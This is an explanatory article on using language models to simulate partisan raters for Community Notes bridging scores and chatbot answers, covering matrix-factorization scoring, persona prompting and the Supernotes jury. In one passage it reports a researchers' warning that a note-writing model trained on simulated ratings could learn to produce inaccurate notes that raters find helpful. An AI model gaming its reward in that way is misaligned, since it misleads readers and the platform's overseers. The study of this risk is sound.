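# Language-model simulations of partisan raters as substitutes for human cross-party judgments

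## What is a bridging judgment, and why simulate the people who make it?

A bridging judgment is a finding that people who usually disagree approve of the same text. The text might be a correction beneath a social media post or a chatbot's answer to a question about gun control. Systems that depend on these judgments need ratings from opposing sides, but volunteers supply them slowly and unevenly. Some researchers and platforms have therefore turned to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as simulated raters. Given a text, a simulated rater predicts the rating that a particular person, or a member of a particular group, would give it.

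The best-documented setting is Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write short notes that add context to posts and rate each other's notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that it began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, and that Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since built similar features. X publishes the ratings and the scoring code, so outsiders can compare a simulation with real raters' judgments. Since September 2025, X has also let AI systems write notes, but people still rate them.

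### Approval from both sides, not from most people

According to X's help page, a note appears publicly if enough contributors from different points of view rate it helpful. In 2022 the company, then called Twitter, explained that the people who find a note helpful must include some who tended to disagree in their past ratings, so a large number of helpful votes is not enough. Meta's *Community Notes* page sets the same condition for Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

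Until 28 February 2022, a Birdwatch note needed helpful votes from at least 84% of its raters, regardless of who they were. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) write in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* that contributors tended to rate notes from their own side as helpful and notes from the other side as not helpful, which left the system open to partisan coordination. Even a threshold that high gives little protection when most of a note's raters are from the same side.

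A bridging judgment concerns approval rather than accuracy, so both camps may like a note that is wrong. The definition also leaves open who counts as "people who usually disagree". A survey can ask respondents for their party, but Community Notes infers viewpoints from votes. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) stresses that these viewpoints are whatever best explains the differences in how users vote, with no preset label such as "liberal" or "conservative". This complicates simulation, because a model told to answer as a conservative relies on a label that the scoring algorithm never uses.

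### From a proposed note to a verdict

Once a contributor has proposed a note, other contributors mark it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The algorithm then gives the note one of three statuses:

- *Needs More Ratings*. Every note starts here, and stays here unless the ratings point clearly one way.
- *Currently Rated Helpful*. The note appears under the post for everyone on X.
- *Currently Rated Not Helpful*. The raters have turned the note down, and the wider public does not see it.

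A note needs at least five ratings before the algorithm can select it for display. According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), a note's status can change at any point for two weeks and then locks.

Such changes are common. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. Of these, 10.0% were displayed, and 30.2% of the displayed notes later lost their helpful status. Notes received a burst of new ratings once they were displayed. Raters who usually agreed with the note's author became more supportive, while raters who usually disagreed became more negative. A note's status at any moment is an estimate from the people who have rated it so far, so "predicting the verdict" could mean predicting the status at first display or the status that lasts.

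### The scoring formula

The algorithm has to separate a note's broad appeal from its appeal to one camp. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, did this with matrix factorization, a technique that recommender systems use to guess which films a viewer will enjoy. It predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as follows:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the overall tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
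- i_u is the leniency of this rater, who may be generous or strict with everything.
- i_n is the note intercept, the part of the note's ratings that neither leniency nor viewpoint explains. It serves as the note's helpfulness score.
- f_u and f_n are the rater factor and the note factor, the positions of the rater and the note on an axis of disagreement. If both lie on the same side of zero, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. If they lie on opposite sides, it goes down.

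Community Notes estimates the last term mainly to set it aside, whereas a film service would use it to recommend films to each viewer. The algorithm infers the positions from the ratings alone, adjusting all the numbers together until its predictions fit the actual ratings as closely as possible. Raters who judge the same notes alike end up close together. X gives each rater one position on a single line, but *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) finds evidence of a second axis.

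Suppose that μ and every i_u are zero, that all left-wing raters sit at −1 and all right-wing raters at +1, and that the fit has no penalties (introduced below). The left's rating of a note is then i_n − f_n and the right's is i_n + f_n. Averaging the two cancels f_n, so the intercept i_n is the midpoint between the two camps' ratings. Now suppose 80 left-wing and 20 right-wing raters judge two notes.

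| | Left's approval | Right's approval | Plain average | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note X | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.78 | −0.30 | 0.60 |
| Note Y | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.69 | −0.025 | 0.675 |

Note X has the higher plain average because four in five raters belong to the camp that likes it, but note Y has the higher intercept. If the crowd shifts to 95 left-wing raters and 5 right-wing ones, note X's average rises to 0.87 while its intercept stays at 0.60. Read as a share of helpful votes, that average would have met the old 84% threshold, even though right-wing raters were no more convinced than before.

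The real fit also penalizes large values. The algorithm minimizes the sum, over all ratings, of (actual rating − predicted rating)², plus 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²), plus 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²). The penalties cover every rater and note. Intercepts are penalized five times as heavily as factors, so the fit explains ratings by viewpoint wherever it can. Wojcik and colleagues chose this weighting because they cared more about keeping poor notes off the platform than about catching every good one.

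If ten left-wing raters and nobody else call a note helpful in the same simplified setting, we can't tell from the ratings alone whether the note is good or merely left-wing. Without penalties, an intercept of 1 with a factor of 0 and an intercept of 0 with a factor of −1 both fit perfectly. With the penalties, the lowest-loss solution puts about a sixth of the approval into the intercept and the rest into the factor, giving a score of roughly 0.17. Replacing five of the ten with right-wing raters who also approve raises the score to about 0.99.

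In the version that Wojcik and colleagues describe, the algorithm labels a note helpful if its intercept is at least 0.40, not helpful if it is −0.08 or less, and needing more ratings otherwise. (The intercepts in the table are on a slightly different scale because in a real fit μ and the leniency terms absorb some of the approval.) After the first fit, the algorithm drops raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, along with some people who wrote poorly rated notes, and then fits everything again.

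X has since added further models and filters, but the intercept still mostly determines which notes are published. Andreou and Sirivianos checked this by fitting the basic one-axis formula to public data on 1.57 million notes. Their intercepts separated published notes from rejected ones with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.880 when they compared published notes with all unpublished ones, including the undecided.

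Wojcik and colleagues tested whether the bridging rule chooses better notes than a vote in a December 2021 survey of 7,387 Twitter users. Compared with readers who saw no note, readers who saw notes from the bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post, and readers who saw notes from the 84% rule were 22% less likely. Democrats found the bridging algorithm's notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans about 10 points. These results probably overstate the algorithm's advantage, since the company's staff ran the survey and used this wave to choose among candidate algorithms. In a second wave, in April 2022, the reduction in agreement was about 26%, though that wave also included notes that scored too low for display. Nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans called the selected notes helpful. So a note can pass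 a bridging test and still leave a sizeable party gap, the difference between the average answers of the two parties' supporters.

### Why the ratings run short

Testing for agreement across camps takes more evidence than counting votes. Bertani and colleagues found that the bridging algorithm reached a verdict on a smaller share of notes than the 84% rule would have. Miller and colleagues report that a note in effect needs about ten ratings to be classed as helpful and about five to be classed as not helpful. In June 2026, 54% of the notes still in Needs More Ratings had fewer than ten, so they had no realistic chance of publication, however good they were.

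Notes that attract attention can collect many ratings. In the June 2026 data that Andreou and Sirivianos used, the median note had 37 ratings, after they removed notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. Yet X had published only 10.85% of those notes. Having many ratings doesn't help a note if they all come from one side, as the example of the ten left-wing raters above shows.

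Signing up more people has not obviously solved this. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, Community Notes had roughly 1.3 million contributors in November 2025, but the numbers of ratings and active contributors had stayed fairly flat for two years. A minority of contributors does most of the rating. Andreou and Sirivianos measure this concentration with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone rates equally often and approaches 1 if one person does all the rating, and get 0.718. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that, in simulations with different pools of raters, which notes appeared often depended on a few dozen very active users.

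Delay is another problem. Bertani and colleagues cite earlier research in which notes appeared on average 26 hours after the post, while half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours.

Meanwhile, the number of texts that need raters is growing. Miller and colleagues credit AI writers with helping to raise the daily number of helpful notes by 86.0% in the year to September 2026, and every note that an AI system proposes draws on the same volunteers. Before the AI writers arrived, Li, De and colleagues (2025) warned in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that because language models can write any number of notes, human raters could be overloaded, or spread so thinly that the most important notes get too little attention.

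### The same test for chatbot answers

Chatbot developers face a similar problem. They commonly train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers, fitting a single reward score to all the choices. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that one score cannot always represent raters whose preferences differ. Pooling choices this way is more like the plain average in the table than the intercept, so an answer that the larger group strongly prefers can beat one that both groups accept.

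Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead propose a bridging standard called maximum equal approval in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. Of all the possible answers to a question, it discards any that another answer beats on one side without doing worse on the other. It then chooses the remaining answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. Note Y would win here too, because neither note would be discarded and Note Y's gap is 0.05, compared with 0.60 for the other note.

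The two rules can still favor different texts. A third text with 0.95 approval on the left and 0.60 on the right would have a midpoint of 0.775, which is higher than note Y's. The simplified intercept would therefore favor the third text, but maximum equal approval would still favor note Y. "Bridging" names a family of rules, and a simulation good enough for one may not be good enough for another.

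To see whether such answers exist, Stray and colleagues took 20 contested American issues, found ten Reddit posts on each, and generated eight answers to every post, 1,600 in all. They asked 7,434 people for their position on an issue and then for their opinion of an answer. This grouped raters by their stated beliefs rather than by how they had voted before. Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 on both sides, on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers that gave each side a short paragraph did best most often. Their approval was on average less than 10% lower than that of answers written purely for the rater's own side, which is a small loss if it holds up outside a survey.

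The study also gives an idea of how much work human bridging judgments take. It produced 208,152 ratings, but each person read only four answers and scored each one on seven questions. That works out to about 19 readers per answer, or nine or ten from each side if they split evenly. When a developer updates a model, its new answers have no ratings.

### Three jobs for a simulated rater

The least demanding use is screening notes before people rate them. A model predicts which candidates have a chance, and people rate only those. X's AI note writer already filters its drafts this way. Human raters can still reject a bad note that the model lets through, but a good note that it blocks never gets rated, so nobody learns of the mistake. An outcome predictor, which predicts the final verdict directly instead of simulating individual raters, can also do this screening.

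Simulated ratings can also help train a model to write notes. Li and colleagues sketch a method for Community Notes called reinforcement learning from community feedback. One model predicts how various types of users would rate a draft, and a program combines those ratings into the note intercept the draft could expect. Training then rewards the writing model for drafts with higher expected intercepts. This can involve far more drafts than volunteers could read, and the separate predicted ratings show which camp objects to a draft, which the final score alone would not show. Li and colleagues warn that the writing model may settle on one bland, inoffensive style or become very good at writing inaccurate notes that people find helpful. People would still rate the finished notes, but the simulation would already have influenced how those notes were written.

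Simulated raters could also replace human raters, so that their combined score decides what gets published or which answer a chatbot gives. Li and colleagues oppose this for Community Notes. They argue that trust in a note comes from the people who evaluate it, not from whoever drafted it, so even a perfectly accurate simulation would not provide it. Replacement also has a practical drawback, because without a later human stage nothing catches the model's errors and no new ratings show when opinion has changed.

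How much error any of these uses can tolerate depends on the scoring rule. Suppose that simulated right-wing raters give note X 0.5 where real ones give it 0.3. In a crowd of 80 left-wing and 20 right-wing raters, the plain average rises only from 0.78 to 0.82. The intercept, which is the midpoint between the two camps' averages, rises from 0.60 to 0.70, so X overtakes note Y's 0.675 and the wrong note wins. Because the midpoint weights the two camps equally, an error about the smaller camp shifts it two and a half times as much as it shifts the plain average.

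## How does a prompted persona produce a partisan rating?

Persona prompting means instructing a general language model to answer as a specified kind of person, such as a 60-year-old conservative Republican. It requires no further training and no record of past ratings, so anyone with access to a model can build a simulated rater in minutes. The prompt contains a description of the person, the text to be rated and a question about it, and a program converts the model's reply into a number.

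### From a description to a score

The designer first decides who the raters are. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave each basic persona the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of a real survey respondent. Some designers add a first-person backstory. The prompt in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) also includes the person's earlier answers, which brings it closer to rater-history models that predict ratings from past ones.

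An interview transcript gives the model much more information about a person than demographics alone. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes a project that built simulated versions of 1,052 Americans and compared their survey answers with those of the real people. Simulations built from interviews matched people's answers almost as well as people matched their own when asked again, while those built from demographics alone did worse.

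Adding more attributes to a persona doesn't always improve the simulation. In the survey data used in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most informative fifth of the attributes carried about half of the predictive information. Richer profiles helped models predict individuals, but the simulated group as a whole sometimes matched the real one less well, which matters for a bridging score because it depends on the group.

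Next comes the prompt. A minimal one for a Community Notes rater might read:

> You are a 60-year-old man from Ohio. You are a conservative Republican and you go to church every week. A social media post claims that crime in your state has doubled in two years. Another user has proposed this note to go under it: "Police figures show a rise of 3% over that period." How would you rate the note? Reply with one digit: 1 for not helpful, 2 for somewhat helpful, 3 for helpful.

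The program can record the digit the model returns or read the probability the model assigns to each digit. Bang and colleagues read the probabilities from two open models. The interface they used for GPT-6.1, a closed OpenAI model, did not provide probabilities, so they took a single answer to each question.

Suppose the model gives the probabilities below for this conservative persona and for a liberal one, and the three answers count as 0, 0.5 and 1.

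| | Not helpful (0) | Somewhat helpful (0.5) | Helpful (1) | Expected rating | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative persona | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.425 | 0 |
| Liberal persona | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 1 |

The designer repeats the call for perhaps 50 conservative and 50 liberal personas, averages the ratings within each camp, and combines the two averages. If everyone in a camp has the same probabilities and the program uses expected ratings, the midpoint between the camps is about 0.61 and the gap is 0.375. If the program keeps only each persona's most likely answer, the midpoint drops to 0.50 and the gap grows to 1. A rule that penalizes the gap, such as maximum equal approval, would then treat a mildly divisive note as completely divisive.

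The designer needs only two averages to compute a midpoint, but would need individual ratings from each persona on many notes to run the actual Community Notes algorithm.

### Silicon sampling, the original version

The procedure derives from silicon sampling, which Argyle, Busby and colleagues described in *Out of One, Many* (2022), published in *Political Analysis* in 2023. They argued that a language model trained on text from many kinds of people contains many biases, each tied to a group's way of thinking and talking. Prompting the model with a description of a person should then produce the response pattern of similar people. Researchers at the time mostly treated a model's bias as a single lean.

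They also had an answer to the objection that internet text overrepresents some groups. The overall chance of a given vote is

P(vote) = Σ_b P(vote | b) · P(b)

where b is a background, P(b) is how common that background is, and P(vote | b) is how people with that background vote. The model's training text gets P(b) wrong. But the researcher can take the backgrounds from a representative survey instead, so the model only has to get P(vote | b) right.

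To test this, Argyle and colleagues wrote first-person backstories for respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. They recorded how likely GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, was to complete "In 2016, I voted for" with each candidate's name. GPT-3 gave Donald Trump 43.2% of the two-party vote in that sample, compared with the 47.7% that respondents reported. Its prediction matched the reported vote for 97% of strong partisans but only 62% of pure independents. The match for pure independents fell to 53% in 2020, close to chance.

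This result from Argyle and colleagues is now old, and predicting partisans' votes was a fairly easy test. The backstories included party and ideology, which nearly determine how a strong partisan votes but not whether that person finds a particular note helpful. Argyle and colleagues also did not claim that the method could simulate a specific individual.

Another difference is that GPT-3 was trained only to continue text, whereas today's chat models are further trained to follow instructions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that this further training makes models worse at giving varied answers in the right proportions. In OLMo-2, a family of open models, the error grew at every stage of this training.

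### Choices that change the rating

The prompt above tells the model to be a conservative. It could instead ask the model to predict how such a man would rate the note, or what share of conservative Republicans would find it helpful.

Jang and colleagues tested two ways of using GPT-4o to predict the public's answers to 100 questions from Pew opinion surveys. When the model played 100 personas, 46% of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. When it estimated the distribution in one call, without personas, the figure was 22%. This comparison was for the public as a whole, but Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, likewise found that models describe a particular group's opinions more accurately than they simulate them. For a score that needs only each camp's average, asking the model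 for that average therefore seems better than simulating raters, but it doesn't produce the individual ratings that the Community Notes algorithm uses.

*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) reports that rewording questions in the third person, a small move away from role-play, brought simulated answers closer to human ones on most items. This may be because the model no longer responds as if it were being evaluated, because it flatters the user less, or because it switches from playing a character to predicting a population. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

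The wording of the persona description matters too. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared direct instructions ("You are…"), third-person instructions ("Think of…") and a mock interview in which the persona states its own attributes. Across five open models, using the interview format or signaling a group through a surname instead of a label reduced stereotyping and brought opinions closer to those of the real groups. However, the study varied race and gender rather than party, and few surnames would identify someone as a Republican.

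Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. Jang and colleagues found that raising it did little to vary the answers. In their repeated trials, 57% of persona-question pairs produced the same answer in all 50 calls. A real person would mostly repeat themselves too, but a persona's handful of attributes describes thousands of people, who don't all agree.

Raising the temperature can't fix this. If the model's scores for the top two options differ by g, the odds between them at temperature T are e^(g/T). In some of Jang and colleagues' tests, g exceeded 14, which gives odds of more than a million to one at the normal temperature of 1. Getting a 70/30 split from a gap of 14 would take a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2. Randomly varying the option order, the question's phrasing and the persona's position in the prompt worked better, cutting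 the error from 0.46 to 0.36.

Most researchers start a fresh model call for each question so that earlier answers can't affect later ones. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) tested whether this is worth the cost by simulating 2,012 Singaporean survey respondents with GPT-5.4. Putting all the questions in one call halved the cost and was slightly more accurate, with an average error of 0.37 standard deviations instead of 0.40. Both methods produced too little variety of opinion, and simulated respondents matched their real counterparts' answers only about 40% of the time.

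A middle course is to ask the questions in order while showing the model its earlier answers. According to *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), this captured the links between a person's answers better than a model trained on separate questions did, but it usually matched each question's overall results less closely. Which error matters more depends on the score. The Community Notes algorithm uses links between answers to place raters, while a midpoint for a single note needs only accurate averages.

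In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) reran a study by Argyle and colleagues that tested whether simulated answers reproduce the pattern of associations between survey items, such as the link between ideology and vote. The rerun used 66 combinations of model, temperature, prompt style and background information, and 53 gave usable results. Their correlations with the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 in the original study.

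The setup that performed best in one of Cummins's studies, an old GPT-3.5 model at a high temperature with full background information, did poorly in the other, which used two psychology scales. A good result for one set of personas is therefore weak evidence that the same setup would work on a different task, such as rating notes.

### Why a hundred personas are not a hundred raters

If the choice of model matters this much, personas on the same model may have a lot in common whatever their descriptions say. He, Zhou and colleagues saw this in a preliminary experiment for *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (September 2026), a study of text annotation. Four models each labeled 825 remarks by tutors three times: as one education expert, as another, and with no persona. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was between about 0.68 and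 0.90 across the three conditions within one model, but only 0.48 to 0.64 between different models playing the same expert.

So judgments clustered by model more than by persona. The personas came from the doctoral theses of two experts on the same project, who probably differ far less than a Democrat and a Republican do, and He and colleagues do not claim that the choice of model caused the pattern. Political personas can have a clearer effect. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, had models judge harmful content as people with extreme political views. Overall accuracy barely changed, but personas with the same ideology agreed with each other more than with their opponents, especially on larger models. (Prompted partisans can in fact end up further apart than real ones, as Bang and colleagues found.)

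A party label can pull two personas apart and still leave all the conservative ones with the same mistaken idea of conservatives. The standard formula for what such a panel is worth is

effective number of raters = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate logically. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

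Judges from the same model family make more similar errors than judges from different families. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, so changing the prompt added less independent information than switching to a different kind of model. Asking one model the same question repeatedly also adds little. In a benchmark test in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten repeated ratings were worth between one and two independent ones.

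At a correlation of 0.53, a hundred raters provide about as much information as 1.9 independent ones, and even at 0.1 they provide only as much as about nine. None of these three studies used partisan personas, and their tasks had correct answers, so the true figure for a simulated jury could be quite different. But a margin of error that treats a hundred personas as a hundred independent people will be too narrow if the personas share any errors.

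Adding personas averages out random error but doesn't reduce the error they share. Wang and colleagues found that simulated groups stopped getting more accurate at around 50 to 100 people. If the model makes simulated right-wing raters too generous to a note, as with note X earlier, a thousand more personas will repeat the error. Using several model families to simulate each camp should help somewhat, although Kohli's results suggest the gain levels off quickly.

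### A persona panel for chatbot answers

One early-stage project, inspired by Community Notes, has used persona prompting to score chatbot answers. Its author put contested questions to three leading models and had eight personas rate how reasonable each answer was. The personas were a libertarian, a collectivist, a nationalist, a globalist, a tech optimist, a tech skeptic, a religious person and a secularist. Their ratings feed into a bridging score.

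All eight personas are prompts to a single model. The author acknowledges this and says only human raters can show whether the panel represents real differences in values. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people, which is slower. The persona project has started collecting its own human ratings through a five-minute online survey.

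## Do models trained on rating histories do better than prompted personas?

Models trained on rating histories mostly do better than prompted personas for people whose past ratings are available, because past ratings reveal more about a person's judgments than age, race or education do. The advantage largely disappears for people with no history. Personas also look better when the aim is to predict a group's average instead of one person's answer.

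*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, describes a 2022 system called Jury Learning that took this approach. It predicted individual votes from the text, the rater's identity and the rater's demographics, and its designers could choose who sat on the simulated jury.

### How Supernotes simulates a jury

De, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, built a jury of this kind for Community Notes. On 91% of posts with a proposed note, no note had won enough support to appear, and useful facts were often scattered across several notes. A Supernote combines these facts in one note. For each post, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes 100 candidates from different selections and orderings of the existing notes. Filters remove candidates that are too long, sound opinionated or add new links. The simulated jury scores the rest, and the highest-scoring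 candidate becomes the Supernote.

A neural network predicts how each juror would rate a candidate. It takes in 1,026 numbers:

- 512 numbers that represent the post.
- 512 numbers that represent the note.
- The rater factor and the rater intercept, which the Community Notes algorithm has already inferred from that person's past ratings.

The first two sets are embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. The only information the network gets about a juror is a position on the axis of disagreement and a degree of leniency, so two jurors with the same pair of numbers get identical predictions. It gets no party, age or name. It outputs a probability for each of the three ratings.

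De and colleagues trained the network on public ratings of English-language notes from 2023 onward. They sorted 2.1 million ratings by date, used the earliest 80% for training and the next 10% for tuning, and kept the latest 10% for testing. A random split would have put ratings of the same note in both training and testing, and the network could have done well by memorizing which notes people liked. They also removed from the later sets any note with ratings on both sides of a boundary between sets.

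To score a candidate, the program draws jurors at random from everyone who has rated notes. It then picks each juror's rating by lottery, using the predicted probabilities. Keeping only the likeliest rating would distort the score, as it did for the personas earlier: a jury whose members each had a 60% chance of answering "helpful" would look unanimous. On past notes, the lottery cut the average error in the final score from 0.16 to 0.09. (Using each juror's expected rating would give the same score on average, without the randomness of the lottery.)

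The last step turns the jury's ratings into a note intercept. The Community Notes algorithm has already estimated μ and each juror's i_u and f_u from real ratings, so only the note's own two numbers are unknown. The program chooses the i_n and f_n that minimize

Σ_u (r_u − μ − i_u − i_n − f_u · f_n)²

where r_u is the simulated rating from juror u. This amounts to drawing a straight line through a scatter plot. Each juror is a point, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis and the rating, after subtracting μ and the juror's leniency, on the vertical axis. The slope of the line is the note factor, and its height at viewpoint zero is the note intercept.

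A uniform draw of jurors probably includes many people who look like centrists only because they have few ratings, since a minority of contributors does most of the rating. Andreou and Sirivianos point out that the penalties in the scoring formula pull people with few ratings more strongly toward zero. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) similarly notes that the algorithm treats new raters as politically neutral until it has enough ratings to place them.

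### How accurate the predictions were

On the held-out ratings, the network reached an AUC of 0.85. For a yes-or-no outcome, AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With three possible ratings, researchers usually average several such comparisons. AUC is more informative here than the share of correct predictions, because a model that always guessed "helpful" would be right about 60% of the time. In the data used in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), 59.6% of ratings were "helpful", 37.4% "not helpful" and only 3.0% "somewhat helpful".

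An AUC of 0.85 is good, but a model could score well without learning what divides the two camps, because some notes please almost everyone and some raters are lenient with everything. De and colleagues compared different types of model with the same inputs, so their results don't show how much the rater factor contributed. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality questionnaires, where models often achieved a low average error by staying close to how people generally answer.

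The test may also have been slightly too easy. De and colleagues computed each rater's two numbers from ratings up to the end of the relevant period, so the numbers for the test period may be based partly on ratings the network had to predict. This overlap could matter for a rater with only ten ratings, though it would hardly affect one with hundreds.

The second measure is precision at 1, which is how often the note with the highest predicted score on a post also has the highest score from real ratings. In a sample of 2,000 test notes, the simulated jury picked the right note 70% of the time, 1.94 times the rate for guessing. It was right for 76% of posts with two notes, 73% of posts with three, and 49% of posts with more than three. Guessing would be right half the time with two notes but at most a quarter of the time with four or more, so the jury still did about twice as well as chance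 on posts with more than three. But a Supernote has to outscore up to 99 other candidates that all draw on the same few notes, and no post in this test had that many notes to choose from.

### What human readers thought

De and colleagues then recruited 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Each participant saw 12 of 100 posts, each with its Supernote and the best existing note, without knowing which was which. They preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. On the scale from 0 to 1, they rated Supernotes 0.76 on average and the existing notes 0.58.

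The existing notes were fairly weak competition for Supernotes. De and colleagues left out any post that already had a note rated helpful, so the "best existing note" was the best of those that had not yet earned that rating. They set the comparison at one hour after the third note appeared, which is when a platform would want a Supernote. But the 75.2% preference for Supernotes over these notes is only weak evidence of how Supernotes compare with notes that X displays.

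Some of the Supernotes' advantage also comes from the language model that wrote the candidates. In a second experiment, 20 people compared Supernotes with randomly chosen candidates for 40 of the posts, and preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time. So the scoring stage helps, although this figure reflects the filters as well as the jury. If preferences combine as chess ratings do, the two results imply that a random candidate would beat the best existing note about 65% of the time. On that rough estimate, which mixes different readers and posts, more than half of the Supernotes' advantage comes from merging the notes rather than from choosing among the results.

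When the random candidate used the same source notes as the Supernote, people preferred the Supernote 59.1% of the time (95% confidence interval, 50% to 68%). So it is unclear whether the scoring stage selects better wording when the content is the same.

### Why did the human scores fall short of the predictions?

De and colleagues included a post in the main experiment only if the simulated jury's predicted score for its Supernote was above 0.4, X's threshold for a helpful note. When they ran the participants' ratings through the Community Notes algorithm, the 100 Supernotes averaged 0.32, below that threshold.

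Supernotes still averaged higher than the existing notes, which averaged 0.24. However, based on De and colleagues' description, the existing notes seem to have kept the values already fitted to X's public ratings, so the two averages may partly reflect different groups of raters.

One possible reason for the shortfall is that each note had few human ratings. The experiment collected 1,008 ratings of 200 notes, or about five per note, and the scoring formula pulls thinly rated notes toward zero. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* gives the size of this effect when the viewpoints are held fixed:

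note score = (sum of what is left of each rating) / (n + λ)

Here n is the number of ratings, λ is the penalty on intercepts, and "what is left" means the rating minus the parts explained by the rater's leniency, the viewpoints and the overall tendency. With five ratings and a penalty of 0.15, the note keeps 5/5.15 of its score, or 97%, so an unpenalized score of 0.40 would become 0.39.

Small panels can also be lopsided. If all five readers come from the same side, the algorithm attributes most of their approval to viewpoint, as with the ten left-wing raters in the earlier example. With 21 participants on each side, about 5% of randomly drawn panels would be this one-sided. If everyone is at −1 or +1 as before, a note that both sides like equally keeps about 93% of its score on average across all possible panels, so 0.40 becomes 0.37.

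Together, these effects explain about 0.03 of a gap of at least 0.08. Every predicted score was above 0.4, so the true gap was larger and the explained share is smaller. Chance variation in the ratings also explains little of the gap, because it raises some notes' scores and lowers others, largely canceling out over 100 notes. This estimate uses only the basic formula. X's full system has further safeguards, and since a note now effectively needs about ten ratings to be classed as helpful, having only five may have hurt the Supernotes more than this calculation suggests.

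Much of the gap probably has other causes. Picking the highest of 100 predictions favors candidates that the network overrates, and so does admitting only posts with scores above 0.4. The participants were paid to judge notes that someone else had chosen, while Community Notes contributors choose what to rate. The network was also trained on notes written by people, but here it scored text from a language model. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these contributed. The average error on past notes was 0.09 in either direction, but here the errors were mostly in one direction. The predictions are therefore more reliable for ranking candidates than for deciding whether one would pass.

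According to Miller and colleagues, Supernotes was tested offline with recruited participants. X's own AI note writer uses ClaimOpinion to choose among its drafts. ClaimOpinion predicts note outcomes and was trained on note statuses and the tags that raters attach to notes.

### Does it help more to know the person or the demographics?

Supernotes was not compared with a persona-based method. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of information directly. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people gave 147,297 ratings of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to predict each person's rating from one of four inputs: the text alone; the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education; the text with an ID number for the rater; or all of these.

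When the model predicted how people in the training data would rate new texts, demographics improved the predictions a little and ID numbers improved them much more. Using both did no better than using the ID alone. The ID is an arbitrary number, but during training the model can associate it with what it learns about that person's rating habits.

The small gain from demographics came mostly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the dataset, such as the only Asian man aged 40 to 44 with a graduate degree. For them, the description identifies the individual, just as an ID number would. Demographics brought no consistent improvement for people with common combinations.

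Orlikowski and colleagues then tested the models on people who were not in the training data. Models given an ID or demographics did not do noticeably better than models given only the text. This is unsurprising for IDs, since the models had never seen them. The demographic result is worse, because personas are meant to work by describing unfamiliar people.

These results don't transfer directly to partisan raters because none of the five tasks was about politics and party was not one of the traits. Party should predict ratings of political notes better than education predicts ratings of politeness.

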